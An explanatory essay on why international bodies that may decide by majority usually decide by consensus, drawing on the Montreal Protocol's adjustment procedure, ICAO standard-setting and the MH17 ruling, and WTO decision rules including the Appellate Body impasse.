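# Why international bodies that can decide by majority almost always decide by consensus

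## What is a majority power, and what does deciding by consensus mean?

Members of an international body can decide by voting, or they can look for a text that nobody opposes and adopt it without a vote, which diplomats call deciding by consensus. Many treaties give a body a majority power, meaning that it can decide by vote and the result binds or affects the members who voted against it. In some of the best-known bodies, governments have this power but hardly ever use it.

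The 1987 *Montreal Protocol*, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is an example. Article 2(9) lets the parties tighten the limits on producing and consuming substances that the treaty already controls. They must first make every effort to agree by consensus. If those efforts fail, they may adopt the change by a two-thirds vote "as a last resort", and the new limits also bind the governments that voted no. The parties have tightened the limits many times and have never used the vote. It seems odd that they keep working to satisfy the last few objectors when two thirds of the votes would be enough.

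### The basic rules

Under unanimity every member must agree, so each has a legal veto. Australia wanted this rule when it and other bauxite producers founded the International Bauxite Association in the 1970s. It was the only developed country among them, and the others accepted the rule so that Australia would join. A simple majority is more than half of the votes. This is the ordinary rule in the United Nations General Assembly, where each state has one vote. A qualified majority is any required share above one half, such as the two thirds in the Montreal Protocol.

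Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, usually according to how much money they contribute. At the Inter-American Development Bank, each member starts with 135 votes and gets more for the capital it puts in. When the threshold for a decision is high, a member with a large share of the votes can block it alone. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires 85 percent of the votes for major institutional changes, and Lockwood Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, put the largest shareholder's portion at 17 percent. The other members together then had only 83 percent, too few to pass such a change without that country.

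Some rules limit the effect of a majority decision or speed it up. An opt-out is a member's right to exempt itself by giving notice within a set time. The International Whaling Commission gives its members this right, and Norway used it against the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling. Under tacit acceptance, a decision takes effect on a set date unless enough members object before then. Technical amendments to the main convention on safety at sea normally come into force this way, unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Under reverse consensus, a decision takes effect unless every member agrees to stop it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) adopts rulings in trade disputes this way.

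Actual bodies mix these elements freely. Posner, in *Voting rules in international organizations*, found the variety bewildering, with some bodies adding vetoes to qualified majorities and others dividing voters into separate chambers.

### Why consensus is not unanimity

The WTO defines consensus in a footnote to Article IX:1 of its founding agreement. As Van den Bossche explains in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, the members have decided by consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects. A government that stays away, or attends and dislikes the text but keeps quiet, therefore cannot block a decision. The sponsors of a proposal only have to get through one meeting without a formal objection, whereas unanimity would require them to get the agreement of all 166 members.

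The two rules have nearly the same effect for a government that is willing to object openly, and some international lawyers see hardly any difference between them. The difference matters for governments that have no delegate in the room and for those whose objections are too mild for them to accept the blame for a failure.

United Nations meetings have produced both unanimity without consensus and consensus without unanimity. In 2018 a conference on the illicit trade in small arms adopted its outcome document by 98 votes to none. Those voting were unanimous, but this was not consensus, because one state had objected to adopting the text "by consensus" and the delegates had already voted on disputed paragraphs about ammunition. In July 2025 a UN working group on the security of information technology adopted its final report by consensus, even though the United States dissociated itself from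 four paragraphs, because it did not block the report. Ebo and Prizeman (2026) describe both cases in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* and warn that such dissociation may encourage states to pick the parts of an agreement they like.

A body may hold a vote just because some members want to abstain. In an example Lockwood Payton cites, the General Assembly passed a resolution on a report of the International Atomic Energy Agency by 146 votes to none, with five governments abstaining to record their disapproval.

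The chair judges whether consensus exists. InforMEA, a United Nations information service on environmental treaties, describes the procedure in its glossary for environmental negotiators. The chair listens to the debate, forms a view of the sense of the meeting, and asks whether there is consensus. If nobody formally objects, the chair declares "It is so decided".

Usually this is uneventful, but chairs have differed over what to do when one or a few states object. *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?* recounts two cases. At the 2010 climate conference in Cancún, the Mexican president of the meeting, Patricia Espinosa, overruled Bolivia's explicit objection and declared consensus to loud applause. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the draft Arms Trade Treaty at a conference whose rules required consensus. Mexico argued that the support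 of the overwhelming majority was enough, because the United Nations had no established definition of consensus. Russia called this a manipulation. The president of the conference ruled that there was no consensus, and supporters took the treaty to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote a few days later.

The stricter reading seems better because, as the same analysis argues, once states settle how many objections a chair may override, they have a voting rule with a very high threshold. The International Renewable Energy Agency has in effect done this, since its statute treats consensus as achieved if no more than two members object. In what follows, consensus means that no member present formally objects.

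### Consensus by rule, by habit, and as a way of negotiating

Some bodies have consensus in their written rules, while others came to use it through practice. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 trade treaty that preceded the WTO, provided for majority decisions with one vote per state and did not mention consensus. Yet by the 1960s, according to a historian quoted in *Decision & Democracy at the WTO* (2021), its members voted only on waivers and the admission of new members. When governments founded the WTO in the 1990s, they committed in Article IX:1 to continue the GATT practice of deciding by consensus. The UN Charter still has no consensus procedure, but Lockwood Payton estimates that the General Assembly adopts roughly three quarters of its resolutions without a vote.

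Consensus can also mean either a way of negotiating or a result. Lockwood Payton separates "process consensus", in which delegates keep bargaining towards a text that all can live with, from "outcome consensus", in which nobody objects at the end. The United Nations conference that wrote the modern law of the sea, from 1973 to 1982, required the process but did not guarantee the outcome. Under a gentleman's agreement of 1974, delegates could not vote on matters of substance until they had exhausted all efforts at consensus. Before voting on a disputed text, they had to decide by a two-thirds majority that those efforts had failed. They eventually voted on the convention.

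A body can also reach consensus as an outcome without much of the process. The Berlin Mandate, adopted in 1995 at the first conference of the parties to the UN climate convention, is formally a consensus decision, but Angela Merkel, the conference president, brought down the gavel while delegates from oil-exporting countries were waving their flags to speak.

### How common is the pattern?

Lockwood Payton found reliable founding rules for 186 international organisations created after 1943. In 68 of them unanimity was the only rule, and another 102 had some other formal voting rule. The remaining 16 are unexplained, so any percentages are rough. Eighteen of the 102 had both a consensus procedure and a formal vote. In 17 of these, the members are supposed to try for consensus first and vote if they fail; the European Union is the exception. Half of the 18 use weighted voting and half give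 each state one vote.

Charters are a poor guide to what happens in meetings, so the count of 18 out of 102 does not show that consensus is rare in practice. The GATT and the General Assembly both fall outside the 18 because their consensus developed informally. Lockwood Payton concedes that nobody can tell from the charters how many other bodies have developed consensus in the same way.

In the conference draft *What Consensus?*, Gould (2016) coded the rules of 219 organisations as they stood in 2012 and found that over 40 percent used consensus as a default rule. The share was 27.2 percent among those founded between 1945 and 1989 and 60 percent among those founded from 1990 on. The dataset in *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton 2015) is larger, at 266 organisations, but Gould objects that it treats consensus as a form of unanimity, which hides the increase. Gould's own figures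 only partly help here, because they include organisations in which consensus is the only rule and which therefore have no majority power to leave unused.

The same distinction can exist within a single organisation. The WTO has majority rules for many decisions, but its members can add an agreement among only some of them to its list of such agreements "exclusively by consensus", as South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026) points out. When a few members blocked a request by 66 others to add an agreement on electronic commerce in February 2025, they were using a veto that the treaty gave them, so the outcome is not puzzling.

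Settling the question would require a record of how often bodies that could vote choose not to, and no such record exists for most bodies. The General Assembly is the best-documented exception. Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby (2022) noted in *Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly* that older databases left out the resolutions the Assembly adopted by consensus. Their *United Nations General Assembly Decision-Making dataset* now covers more than 22,000 decisions from 1946 to 2023, including those made without a vote.

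Some of the Assembly's committees vote too often for "almost always" to apply to them. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on 49 of the 63 drafts it adopted at the Assembly's eightieth session, in 2025, and held another 160 votes on single paragraphs. The Third Committee, which deals with social and human rights questions, votes on about a third of its texts. The committees on economic, budgetary and legal matters mostly proceed by consensus. All these committees have the same member states and can vote, so the voting rule alone cannot explain the difference. Most of these votes are also not exercises of a majority power in the full sense, because General Assembly resolutions are generally recommendations.

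Decision-making under disarmament treaties differs from that in the disarmament committee. The conferences that review the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may vote by a two-thirds majority after a 48-hour pause, but Ebo and Prizeman report that the conferences have never used this option to adopt a decision, even when the alternative was to end without a final document. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a more telling case, because its supporters deliberately left the consensus forums and adopted it by 122 votes to 1. Yet in their three meetings since then, the parties have taken every decision by consensus, though their rules also allow a two-thirds vote. The claim that bodies "almost always" decide by consensus therefore needs separate evidence for each regime.

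### The shadow of the vote

The shadow of the vote is the influence that a possible vote has on bargaining even when nobody calls one. Suppose that 90 governments are negotiating under a two-thirds rule, so that 60 votes carry a text if all of them vote. If 70 are known to support it, the other 20 cannot stop it, but they can still bargain for whatever the majority will concede to avoid a vote, perhaps a later deadline or some money. If only 50 support it, the opponents can hold out for much more. Under unanimity, a single opponent could hold out in either case. The texts would be different, even though all of these negotiations might end with a chair asking for objections and hearing none.

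In the IMF, the influence of a possible vote on consensus decisions is almost official. The chair of its Executive Board ordinarily establishes the "sense of the meeting" instead of holding a formal vote, and Gould notes that the Fund understands this as a position backed by directors with enough votes to carry it. Elsewhere the influence may be weak. If governments have not voted for decades and nobody believes they will start now, the right to vote gives the majority little bargaining power. The influence is also hard to measure, because a decision made without a vote leaves no tally to compare it with.

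The shadow of a vote explains how a majority power can matter without being used, but not why governments prefer not to use it. One explanation is that they fear states that lose a vote will refuse to carry out the decision, or leave. Another is legitimacy, since a text that nobody opposed is easier to defend than one forced on some members. A third is that powerful states may find it easier to get their way in private than in a recorded vote. In Lockwood Payton's version, whichever group expects to be outvoted will press for consensus. Negotiators may also combine several decisions into a package, so that those who lose on one gain on another and nobody is left to outvote. Gould's preferred explanation is secrecy, because without a recorded vote politicians in democracies have less to answer for at home. Finally, a vote may be unnecessary when everyone already knows how it would turn out.

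## How do the ozone treaty and the civil aviation organisation adopt binding rules?

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten an existing limit through a procedure called an adjustment, and the new limit takes effect without national parliaments having to ratify it. The member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, have given a comparable power to a council of 36 states. An outvoted state is far freer to depart from a rule in ICAO than under the ozone treaty.

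### From assessment to binding limit

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* sets out the steps for making an adjustment, which must be based on an expert assessment. Three panels advise the parties, one on the state of the ozone layer, one on the effects of its loss on health and nature, and one on technology and costs, and they produce full assessments every four years. A government that wants a stricter limit then submits a proposal, which the treaty's secretariat must send to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.

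At the meeting, the parties must exhaust all efforts at consensus before they may vote. After they adopt an adjustment, the UN Secretary-General notifies every party, and the new limits enter into force six months after the notice unless the parties have chosen another date. After a meeting in Vienna in December 1995, the UN notice *Adoption of Adjustments* (1995) gave 5 August 1996 as the date when new rules for three groups of chemicals would bind all parties.

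Article 2(9) contains no opt-out, so a government that had voted against an adjustment could only comply, break the treaty or withdraw from it.

To add a new chemical or a new kind of obligation, the parties need an amendment. They can also adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote, but it binds only the states that ratify it, so the outvoted minority can stay out. A majority can bind the states it outvotes only through adjustments.

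At one meeting in September 1997, the parties used an adjustment to bring forward the end date for methyl bromide, a pesticide, and an amendment to create a licensing system for trade in ozone-depleting chemicals. According to the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997), the adjustments needed only the six months' notice, while the amendment had to wait for 20 ratifications. Ten years later, Earth Negotiations Bulletin's report on the parties' nineteenth meeting, *Montreal Protocol MOP 19* (2007), listed 157 ratifications of the 1997 amendment among the 191 parties, and 132 of a later amendment, adopted in 1999.

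An adjustment can only tighten limits that a party has already accepted, so a state that never ratified the amendment controlling a chemical is not bound by later changes to those limits. Each government therefore decides for itself whether to accept control of a chemical, but once it accepts, the other parties can speed up the timetable. By 2016 all 197 parties had ratified every amendment then in existence, so adjustments to the limits in those amendments applied to all of them.

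### The double majority

Under the original 1987 text, an adjustment needed the support of two thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of the total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Industrialised countries used most of these chemicals at the time, so a few large consumers could have blocked any adjustment. Developing countries had no similar protection.

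The parties removed the consumption test at their 1990 London meeting. Under the new wording, in UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), the two-thirds majority must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.

Suppose that 150 developing countries and 50 others vote, which is close to the treaty's present membership. A two-thirds majority is 134 votes. The developing countries could reach that number alone, but they would still need 26 of the 50 others. If all 50 others were in favour, they would need 84 developing countries to reach 134, which is more than half of the 150. With these numbers, the two-thirds threshold already guarantees a majority of developing countries, so the requirement for a majority in each group now mainly protects the industrialised side. Any 25 industrialised countries can block an adjustment, and the European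 Union's 27 member states could do so by themselves.

The London amendment also created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance in developing ones, meaning the extra expense that the treaty causes, such as converting a refrigerator factory to a different gas. The 1987 treaty had already given developing countries with low consumption per person a grace period, and the amendment let them delay the controls on the newly added chemicals by ten years as well. Countries that are outvoted cannot opt out, but if one of these developing countries cannot comply because the promised money or technology has not arrived, it may notify the secretariat. The other parties must then consider its case, and they may not start non-compliance proceedings against it in the meantime.

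### The 2007 agreement on HCFCs

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are gases used in air conditioners, refrigerators and insulating foam. Industry adopted them as a temporary replacement for the more destructive chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and the Multilateral Fund paid for many developing countries to make the switch. But HCFCs still damage the ozone layer and are powerful greenhouse gases. Until 2007 the treaty required industrialised countries to give them up by 2030 and developing countries by 2040.

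Developing countries strongly opposed an earlier date when the idea first came up, about six years before the parties met in Montreal in September 2007. By that meeting, the parties had six proposals for one. The United States, Micronesia, Mauritania and Mauritius had each made their own, Argentina and Brazil had made one jointly, and so had Iceland, Norway and Switzerland. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the American delegation was keen to achieve something on climate outside the UN climate treaty, shortly before high-level climate meetings in Washington and New York. Argentina and Brazil wanted the earlier dates legally linked to the funding.

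China, the largest producer of HCFCs, had been the main opponent. Its delegates pointed to the lack of alternative technologies and the cost to its economy. Kuwait thought a faster timetable unrealistic when Asian cities were growing so quickly. Russia expected difficulties too, and it could not get help from the Fund because it does not count as a developing country under the treaty. Japan was willing to maintain payments to the Fund but not to increase them.

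The delegates discussed all this in an open group on Monday. From Tuesday to Friday a smaller group met in private, with advice from the Fund, the technology panel and a German development agency. Most participants revealed little until they had settled the whole package.

Money took up much of the week. The other long argument was over the baseline, the amount from which a developing country would measure its cuts. HCFC use was growing fast in these countries, so a later baseline meant a higher limit. If a country used 100 tonnes in 2008 and its use grew by 10 percent a year, its average would be 105 tonnes for 2008–2009 and 115.5 for 2009–2010. After a 10 percent cut, it could still use 94.5 tonnes with the earlier baseline and about 104 with the later one. The United States wanted 2008–2009, while many developing countries wanted 2009–2010 or later. Early on Friday evening the group settled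 on 2009–2010, and developing countries accepted larger percentage cuts in exchange.

| | Industrialised countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Old end date | 2030 | 2040 |
| New end date | 2020 | 2030 |
| Freeze at the baseline | already in force | 2013 |
| Cuts on the way | 75% by 2010, 90% by 2015 | 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020, 67.5% by 2025 |
| Allowance afterwards for servicing old equipment | 0.5% until 2030 | 2.5% a year on average until 2040 |

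In return, the decision promised developing countries "stable and sufficient" support from the Fund to meet all the agreed extra costs, and access to the best available substitutes on favourable terms. Earth Negotiations Bulletin credits these commitments with making China more flexible. Developing countries also had reason to agree because the Fund had nearly finished its work on older chemicals, and some observers feared that donors would stop paying into it unless it had a new task.

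The decision did not specify a sum. Donors had agreed to provide $470.4 million for 2006–2008. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016) lists budgets of $450 million for 2012–2014 and $507.5 million for 2015–2017. These budgets cover all of the Fund's work, not just the 2007 deal, but they suggest that donors kept their payments roughly steady. By October 2016 the Fund had approved money for 142 national plans to phase out HCFCs and for a plan to end their production in China.

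Kuwait got a smaller concession. That same Friday evening, the parties approved its request for a study of alternatives to HCFCs in cooling equipment, including in difficult climates.

The parties adopted the adjustment without a vote. *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation* describes it as a consensus of all 191 parties, but only 160 attended, so the other 31 could not object. Russia was present and did not block the decision, but its delegate said at the closing session that his country would find the new timetable difficult. China's delegate also mentioned the economic burden but committed his country to the targets.

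The meeting lasted five days. IGSD, an advocacy group that had spent a year persuading governments of the climate benefits, counted seven days of negotiations. The process took about six years from the first suggestion of an earlier date.

The supporters might have had enough votes to win without China, since many developing countries favoured an earlier date if someone paid for it. A vote could have imposed the dates on China, but the supporters still would not have known whether China would keep to them. By negotiating, they got a public commitment from China, whose factories mattered most.

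### Have the parties ever voted on an adjustment?

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists seven meetings that have adopted adjustments, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. Grist, an American environmental magazine, reported in November 2025 that the parties did not vote on anything until 2016. If that is right, the first six rounds of adjustments passed without a vote. Grist did not explain what the parties voted on in 2016, but it cannot have been one of the listed adjustments, because none was adopted that year.

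The evidence for 2018 is weaker because Grist's statement does not cover that year. The common claim that the parties have never voted on an adjustment is therefore well supported up to 2007 but only probable after that.

When the parties to the ozone treaty cannot agree, they usually postpone the decision. In 2005 the European Community proposed an adjustment that would have changed the methyl bromide timetable for developing countries. The parties could have voted on the proposal if talks had failed, but they postponed it. In 2007 Kenya withdrew a proposal on harmful trade in the same pesticide after delegates failed to agree on it, and planned to raise it again the following year.

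Waiting for agreement sometimes requires another meeting. In 2003 the parties to the ozone treaty could not agree on which farmers might continue to use methyl bromide after the 2005 deadline, so they called an extraordinary meeting for the first time. That meeting, in March 2004, settled the exemptions for only one year. The parties also failed to finish the next year's exemptions, and held a second extraordinary meeting in July 2005.

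The parties to the ozone treaty have continued to seek consensus in more hostile times. In 2025 they could not agree on the members of the committee that reviews compliance because of a dispute over which states belong to the Eastern European group. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Summary of background information on membership* (2026), they continued discussions between meetings and scheduled an extraordinary meeting in Bangkok for 14 July 2026.

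Some delegations take pride in deciding by consensus. During the 2016 talks in Kigali on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), another family of refrigerants, Mauritius called transparency and consensus trademarks of the ozone process. Delegates finished the Kigali amendment at 6:54 on a Saturday morning, seven years after they first considered a proposal to control HFCs.

### How ICAO adopts a standard

The ozone treaty and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) both regulate halons, ozone-depleting chemicals that aircraft carry to put out fires. Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted that by 2016 ICAO had approved a requirement to replace halons in the cargo bays of all new aircraft designs by 2024. ICAO adopts such technical rules under the 1944 Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of international civil aviation.

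Under Article 37, states commit to making their aviation rules as uniform as practicable, and ICAO adopts common standards to help them do so. The standards cover subjects such as airports, air traffic control, pilots' licences, airworthiness and accident investigation. ICAO also adopts recommended practices, which it considers desirable but not necessary.

Article 90 lets the Council adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote, or 24 of its 36 members, at a meeting called for that purpose. The Council then sends the text to all 193 member states. The standard takes effect after three months, or later if the Council allows more time, unless a majority of the member states register their disapproval before then. Under this system of tacit acceptance, 97 governments would have to object in time to stop a standard. No majority is known to have done so.

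On paper, 24 governments can make a rule for 193, including 157 that have no seat on the Council. But Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or considers a different rule necessary. The state must notify ICAO of the difference. If it does not change its own rules to match an amended standard, it has 60 days to give notice. The Council then informs the other states, but it cannot refuse the difference.

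### How binding are the standards?

A standard binds a state unless the state properly declares a difference, which lets it keep its own rule on that point. Article 38 therefore works much like an opt-out, on the condition that all other states learn exactly where the state departs from the common rule.

That information can harm the state concerned. Article 33 requires countries to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences only if the requirements behind them are at least equal to ICAO's minimum standards, so an airline from a country with lax rules may have trouble flying abroad. A government can easily depart from a standard on a detail that foreign pilots can read about and work around, but departing from one on the safety of its aircraft is much riskier.

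The treaty is stricter over the high seas, where Article 12 directly applies the rules of the air made under the Convention and states cannot substitute their own. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether to call the rest of the standards "binding". They are mandatory by default, but a state can depart from them if it is willing to do so openly and accept how other states react.

The Council has good reason to look for wide support. If 24 members passed a standard that many states disliked, those states could declare differences, creating the patchwork of national rules that Article 37 was meant to prevent.

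Most of the bargaining takes place before a standard reaches the Council. Technical panels of specialists from governments and industry draft the standard. The Air Navigation Commission, a body of 19 experts, reviews the draft, asks the member states for comments, revises the text and recommends it to the Council. By then the experts have usually dealt with the serious objections, and standards generally pass with little opposition.

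Article 90 requires the Council to vote, so a standard that nobody opposes is, strictly speaking, adopted unanimously rather than by consensus. The difference is small when every member is content, but members who stay silent do not count towards the 24 votes needed. There is also less evidence about the Council's practice than about the ozone treaty. Showing how often the Council overrides some of its members would require a count of the votes against standards, not just a description of the procedure.

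### The vote on flight MH17

The Council also decides disputes between member states about the Convention. These decisions need only a majority of the Council's members, and a state may not vote on a dispute to which it is a party.

On 17 July 2014 a surface-to-air missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia at ICAO in 2022, and the Council voted in March 2023 to hear it, according to Reuters' *U.N. aviation council votes to hear MH17 case against Russia* (2023). After written arguments and hearings over several sessions, the Council voted on 12 May 2025 that Russia had broken Article 3 *bis* of the Convention, which forbids states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

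ICAO's announcement did not give a vote tally. The Dutch government's *ICAO Council* (2025) described the majority as large, and the UK government's *MH17* (2025) described it as clear. The Council adopted the finding even though some members evidently did not support it.

The Council probably could not have reached this result by consensus. Negotiators can move the end date for a chemical from 2040 to 2030, or give a country a little more for servicing old equipment. The question of whether Russia unlawfully shot down an airliner allowed no such compromise. Neither money nor an exemption would have made Russia accept the finding, so the Council had to vote or leave the question open.

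According to ICAO, the MH17 decision was the first time its Council ruled on the merits of a dispute between member states. Australia and the Netherlands won the vote but still needed Russia's cooperation. They next asked the Council to order Russia to negotiate with them over reparation, and to oversee the talks to keep them to a timetable.

### Experts, money and exemptions

Chemical limits and aviation standards suit consensus better than that dispute did, partly because specialists can narrow the disagreement before governments take a position. In 2007 the technology panel recommended phasing out HCFCs earlier and described the available substitutes. But its task force had not compared the substitutes' cost-effectiveness, and the delegates still had to settle who would pay.

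Expert preparation was not enough to settle the dispute over methyl bromide either. The parties had a technical committee on the pesticide, but they still needed two extraordinary meetings. In 2004 they agreed to let some farmers keep using it and to limit how much manufacturers could newly produce. Countries had to cover any use above that limit from existing stocks.

Such exemptions make it easier for a reluctant government to accept a general rule, and the other parties can reduce them later. The parties allowed about 7,500 tonnes of methyl bromide for critical uses in 2008. At their 2007 meeting, they cut the amount to about 4,400 tonnes for 2009 and gave the United States 20 percent less than it had requested. At the same meeting, they let the European Union, Russia and the United States use a total of 694 tonnes of CFCs in medical inhalers, although Argentina had argued that alternatives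 existed.

Under the ozone treaty, a country must ask the other parties for these exemptions, while Article 38 lets an ICAO member declare a difference by itself. ICAO offers technical assistance to poorer countries but has no equivalent of the Multilateral Fund. The ozone parties therefore need money and negotiated exceptions to win the agreement of reluctant countries, whereas ICAO can leave more of the adjustment to each state. If an ozone party were outvoted and refused both funding and an exemption, it would have no right like the one in Article 38 to declare a difference.

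## How do the WTO and the IMF reach decisions without voting?

The WTO gives each of its 166 members one vote, while the IMF gives its 191 members votes roughly in proportion to the size of their economies. Governments rarely count votes in either body. Any WTO member, however small, can stop most decisions by objecting at the meeting. At the IMF, however, the influence of an objection is about proportional to the votes held by those who support it, even if nobody calls for a vote.

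### What WTO members may decide by vote

WTO members take their main decisions in the Ministerial Conference, which meets at least every two years, and in the General Council, where ambassadors act for the ministers between those meetings. Under Article IX:1 of the WTO's founding agreement, signed in Marrakesh in 1994, members seek consensus first and vote if they cannot reach it, unless the agreement provides otherwise. An ordinary decision then needs a simple majority of the votes cast. The European Union has one vote for each of its member states in the WTO, according to the text reproduced in the WTO's *Article IX Decision-Making*.

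Some decisions need a larger majority. Members can vote by a three-quarters majority to adopt an interpretation, which settles what a trade rule means for everyone, or to grant a waiver, which releases a member from an obligation for a limited time. Before voting on a waiver, they must spend up to 90 days seeking consensus. Three quarters of all members means 125 of the 166 must vote yes, so abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting no. Admitting a new member takes two thirds of all members, or 111 votes.

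Governments have left most of these powers unused. The annual budget needs a two-thirds vote that includes more than half of the members, but members have adopted it by consensus (Pan 2025, *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body*). Ehlermann and Ehring (2005), in *Decision-Making in the World Trade Organization*, described the power to adopt interpretations as unused ten years after the WTO opened. They wanted members to start using it, and to keep seeking consensus but with "a visible shadow of a vote" behind the talks.

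### Which amendments bind the members that oppose them?

Article X governs changes to the treaties. A member puts a proposal to the Ministerial Conference, which normally has 90 days to agree by consensus to send it to governments for acceptance. If consensus fails, two thirds of the members can vote to send it anyway. Governments must still accept the amendment before it takes effect, and the number of acceptances required depends on its subject.

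| What the amendment would change | When it takes effect | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| The rules on decisions and amendments (Articles IX and X), tariff commitments, and the core rules on treating all trading partners equally | When every member has accepted it | Everyone |
| Most other rules on goods and intellectual property, if members' rights or obligations would change | When two thirds have accepted it | Only the members that accept it |
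| The same rules, if rights and obligations would stay as they are | When two thirds have accepted it | Everyone |
| The procedures for settling disputes | When the Ministerial Conference approves it by consensus | Everyone |

A WTO amendment that changes members' rights and obligations binds only the members that accept it, and an amendment is treated as this kind unless three quarters of the members decide otherwise. A government that dislikes a new obligation can therefore usually decline it. The 2022 agreement on fisheries subsidies, for example, came into force in September 2025, after two thirds of the members had accepted it, and it binds only those that have.

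Article X also lets three quarters of the members put a government's membership at risk if it does not accept an amendment they consider important enough. A government that has not accepted the amendment by a set date is free to leave the WTO, but may stay only with the Ministerial Conference's consent. Members are not known to have used this provision.

A majority of WTO members thus has much less power than Article IX alone suggests. It can admit a country, excuse a member from its obligations or interpret an existing rule, and the outvoted members must accept the result. But it generally cannot impose a new trade obligation on them. Since writing new rules is a large part of the WTO's purpose, this limit helps explain its reliance on consensus.

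### From GATT votes to the ballots of 1995

The WTO inherited the habit of consensus from the GATT, even though the GATT's rules required only a simple majority for most decisions. A waiver required two thirds of the votes cast, including those of more than half of all the parties. In the GATT's early years, governments did vote on important matters. In 1955, for example, they voted to grant the United States a waiver that let it keep restricting farm imports.

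The GATT grew from 23 parties at its start to 128 by the end of 1994. Many of the newcomers were former colonies with little trade, and under equal voting they could together have outvoted the countries that did most of the trading. Consensus avoided this without formally taking anyone's vote away. It also suited small countries, because each gained the right to object. In Richard Steinberg's theory of trade bargaining, the big economies could accept this equality because they shaped the texts beforehand.

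*Section 3532 Implementation of Uruguay Round Agreements*, part of the American law that put the WTO treaties into effect, still makes it a US objective that the WTO continue to decide by consensus. The US trade representative must consult congressional committees before any WTO vote on an interpretation, an amendment, a waiver or a new member.

The WTO held votes in its first year. On 31 July 1995 the General Council approved the report on Ecuador's application to join and sent the application to a postal ballot. Raghavan (1995), in *Ecuador's Accession for Ballot*, reported that two thirds of the 105 members had to approve it within 30 days. The Council also sent several waivers to a ballot. *Tensions Between Consensus and Voting in WTO Decision-Making*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, is therefore slightly wrong that voting never takes place there. But nobody used these ballots to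 overrule an opponent. The Council had already accepted Ecuador's terms, and the vote was a formality that the treaty seemed to require.

Members soon stopped holding formal votes on waivers and new members as a matter of course. On 15 November 1995 the General Council adopted a statement on decision-making procedures, listed in the WTO's official volume for that year, under which it would seek consensus on these matters as on everything else. A government that had a problem with a waiver or an application was expected to attend the meeting, since the others would take its absence to mean that it had no objection. Members could still ask for a vote, but they have hardly voted since.

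### The Appellate Body

The Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, had seven members, three of whom heard each case. The Dispute Settlement Body, which is the General Council meeting under another name and with its own chair, appoints them for four-year terms. The United States has refused to let it fill any vacancy since 2017. Two of the last three members finished their terms in December 2019, leaving too few to hear an appeal, and the last one left in November 2020.

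A government that loses a case can now appeal to a court with no judges, and the ruling against it then goes unadopted. Without an appeal, members would adopt the ruling almost automatically, by reverse consensus. Pan counted 31 such cases in late 2024.

The United States objects that the judges made rules instead of applying them. It referred to 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 at a meeting on 24 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). It argued in USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) that limits on the judges protect the country from rules that Congress never approved, and it questioned the point of raising the matter at every meeting.

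The other members still ask to start filling the vacancies. In November 2017, 23 members made the request, and by November 2026 Colombia was making it for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members. In April 2025, when there were 130 sponsors, Van den Bossche, a former chair of the Appellate Body, added the European Union's 27 states and counted 157. Either count is enough to win under any majority rule in the WTO agreement, but the members may not be allowed to vote on this subject.

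The Dispute Settlement Understanding, the WTO treaty on disputes, requires the Dispute Settlement Body to decide by consensus. Footnote 3 to Article IX:1 confirms that the General Council may decide only under that rule when it convenes as the Dispute Settlement Body.

Steptoe argues that the footnote leaves a way around the blockage. It mentions the General Council when it deals with disputes, but not the Ministerial Conference. Article IV:1 gives the ministers authority over all matters under the multilateral trade agreements, which include the treaty on disputes. The ordinary rule for ministers is a majority of the votes cast, so they could appoint the judges that way. If the treaty on disputes conflicts with the WTO agreement, the WTO agreement prevails. The General Council might do the same when it stands in for the ministers, but Steptoe thinks a special ministerial meeting would be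 safer.

Gao, in *Beyond the MPIA*, also favours appointing judges by majority, and would let the General Council do it. Pan supports this by arguing that lawyers should read an organisation's founding treaty in a way that keeps the organisation working. To reassure governments that worry about a precedent, Pan would have the Council appoint fewer than seven judges, to make clear that the vote was an emergency measure and that members still had to negotiate a full restoration.

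Vidigal (2020) rejects the idea in *Appointing Appellate Body Members by Majority*. The same Article IV:1 requires the ministers to follow the specific decision-making rules of the relevant trade agreement, and the agreement on disputes requires consensus. Three quarters of the members could not get around this by adopting an interpretation, because Article IX:2 forbids interpretations that undermine the amendment rules, and members can amend the treaty on disputes only by consensus. Vidigal also relies on a 1950 opinion of the International Court of Justice. Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania had refused to appoint their members to commissions meant to settle disputes under their peace treaties. The court found that even an unlawful refusal did not allow anyone else to set up the commissions in a different way.

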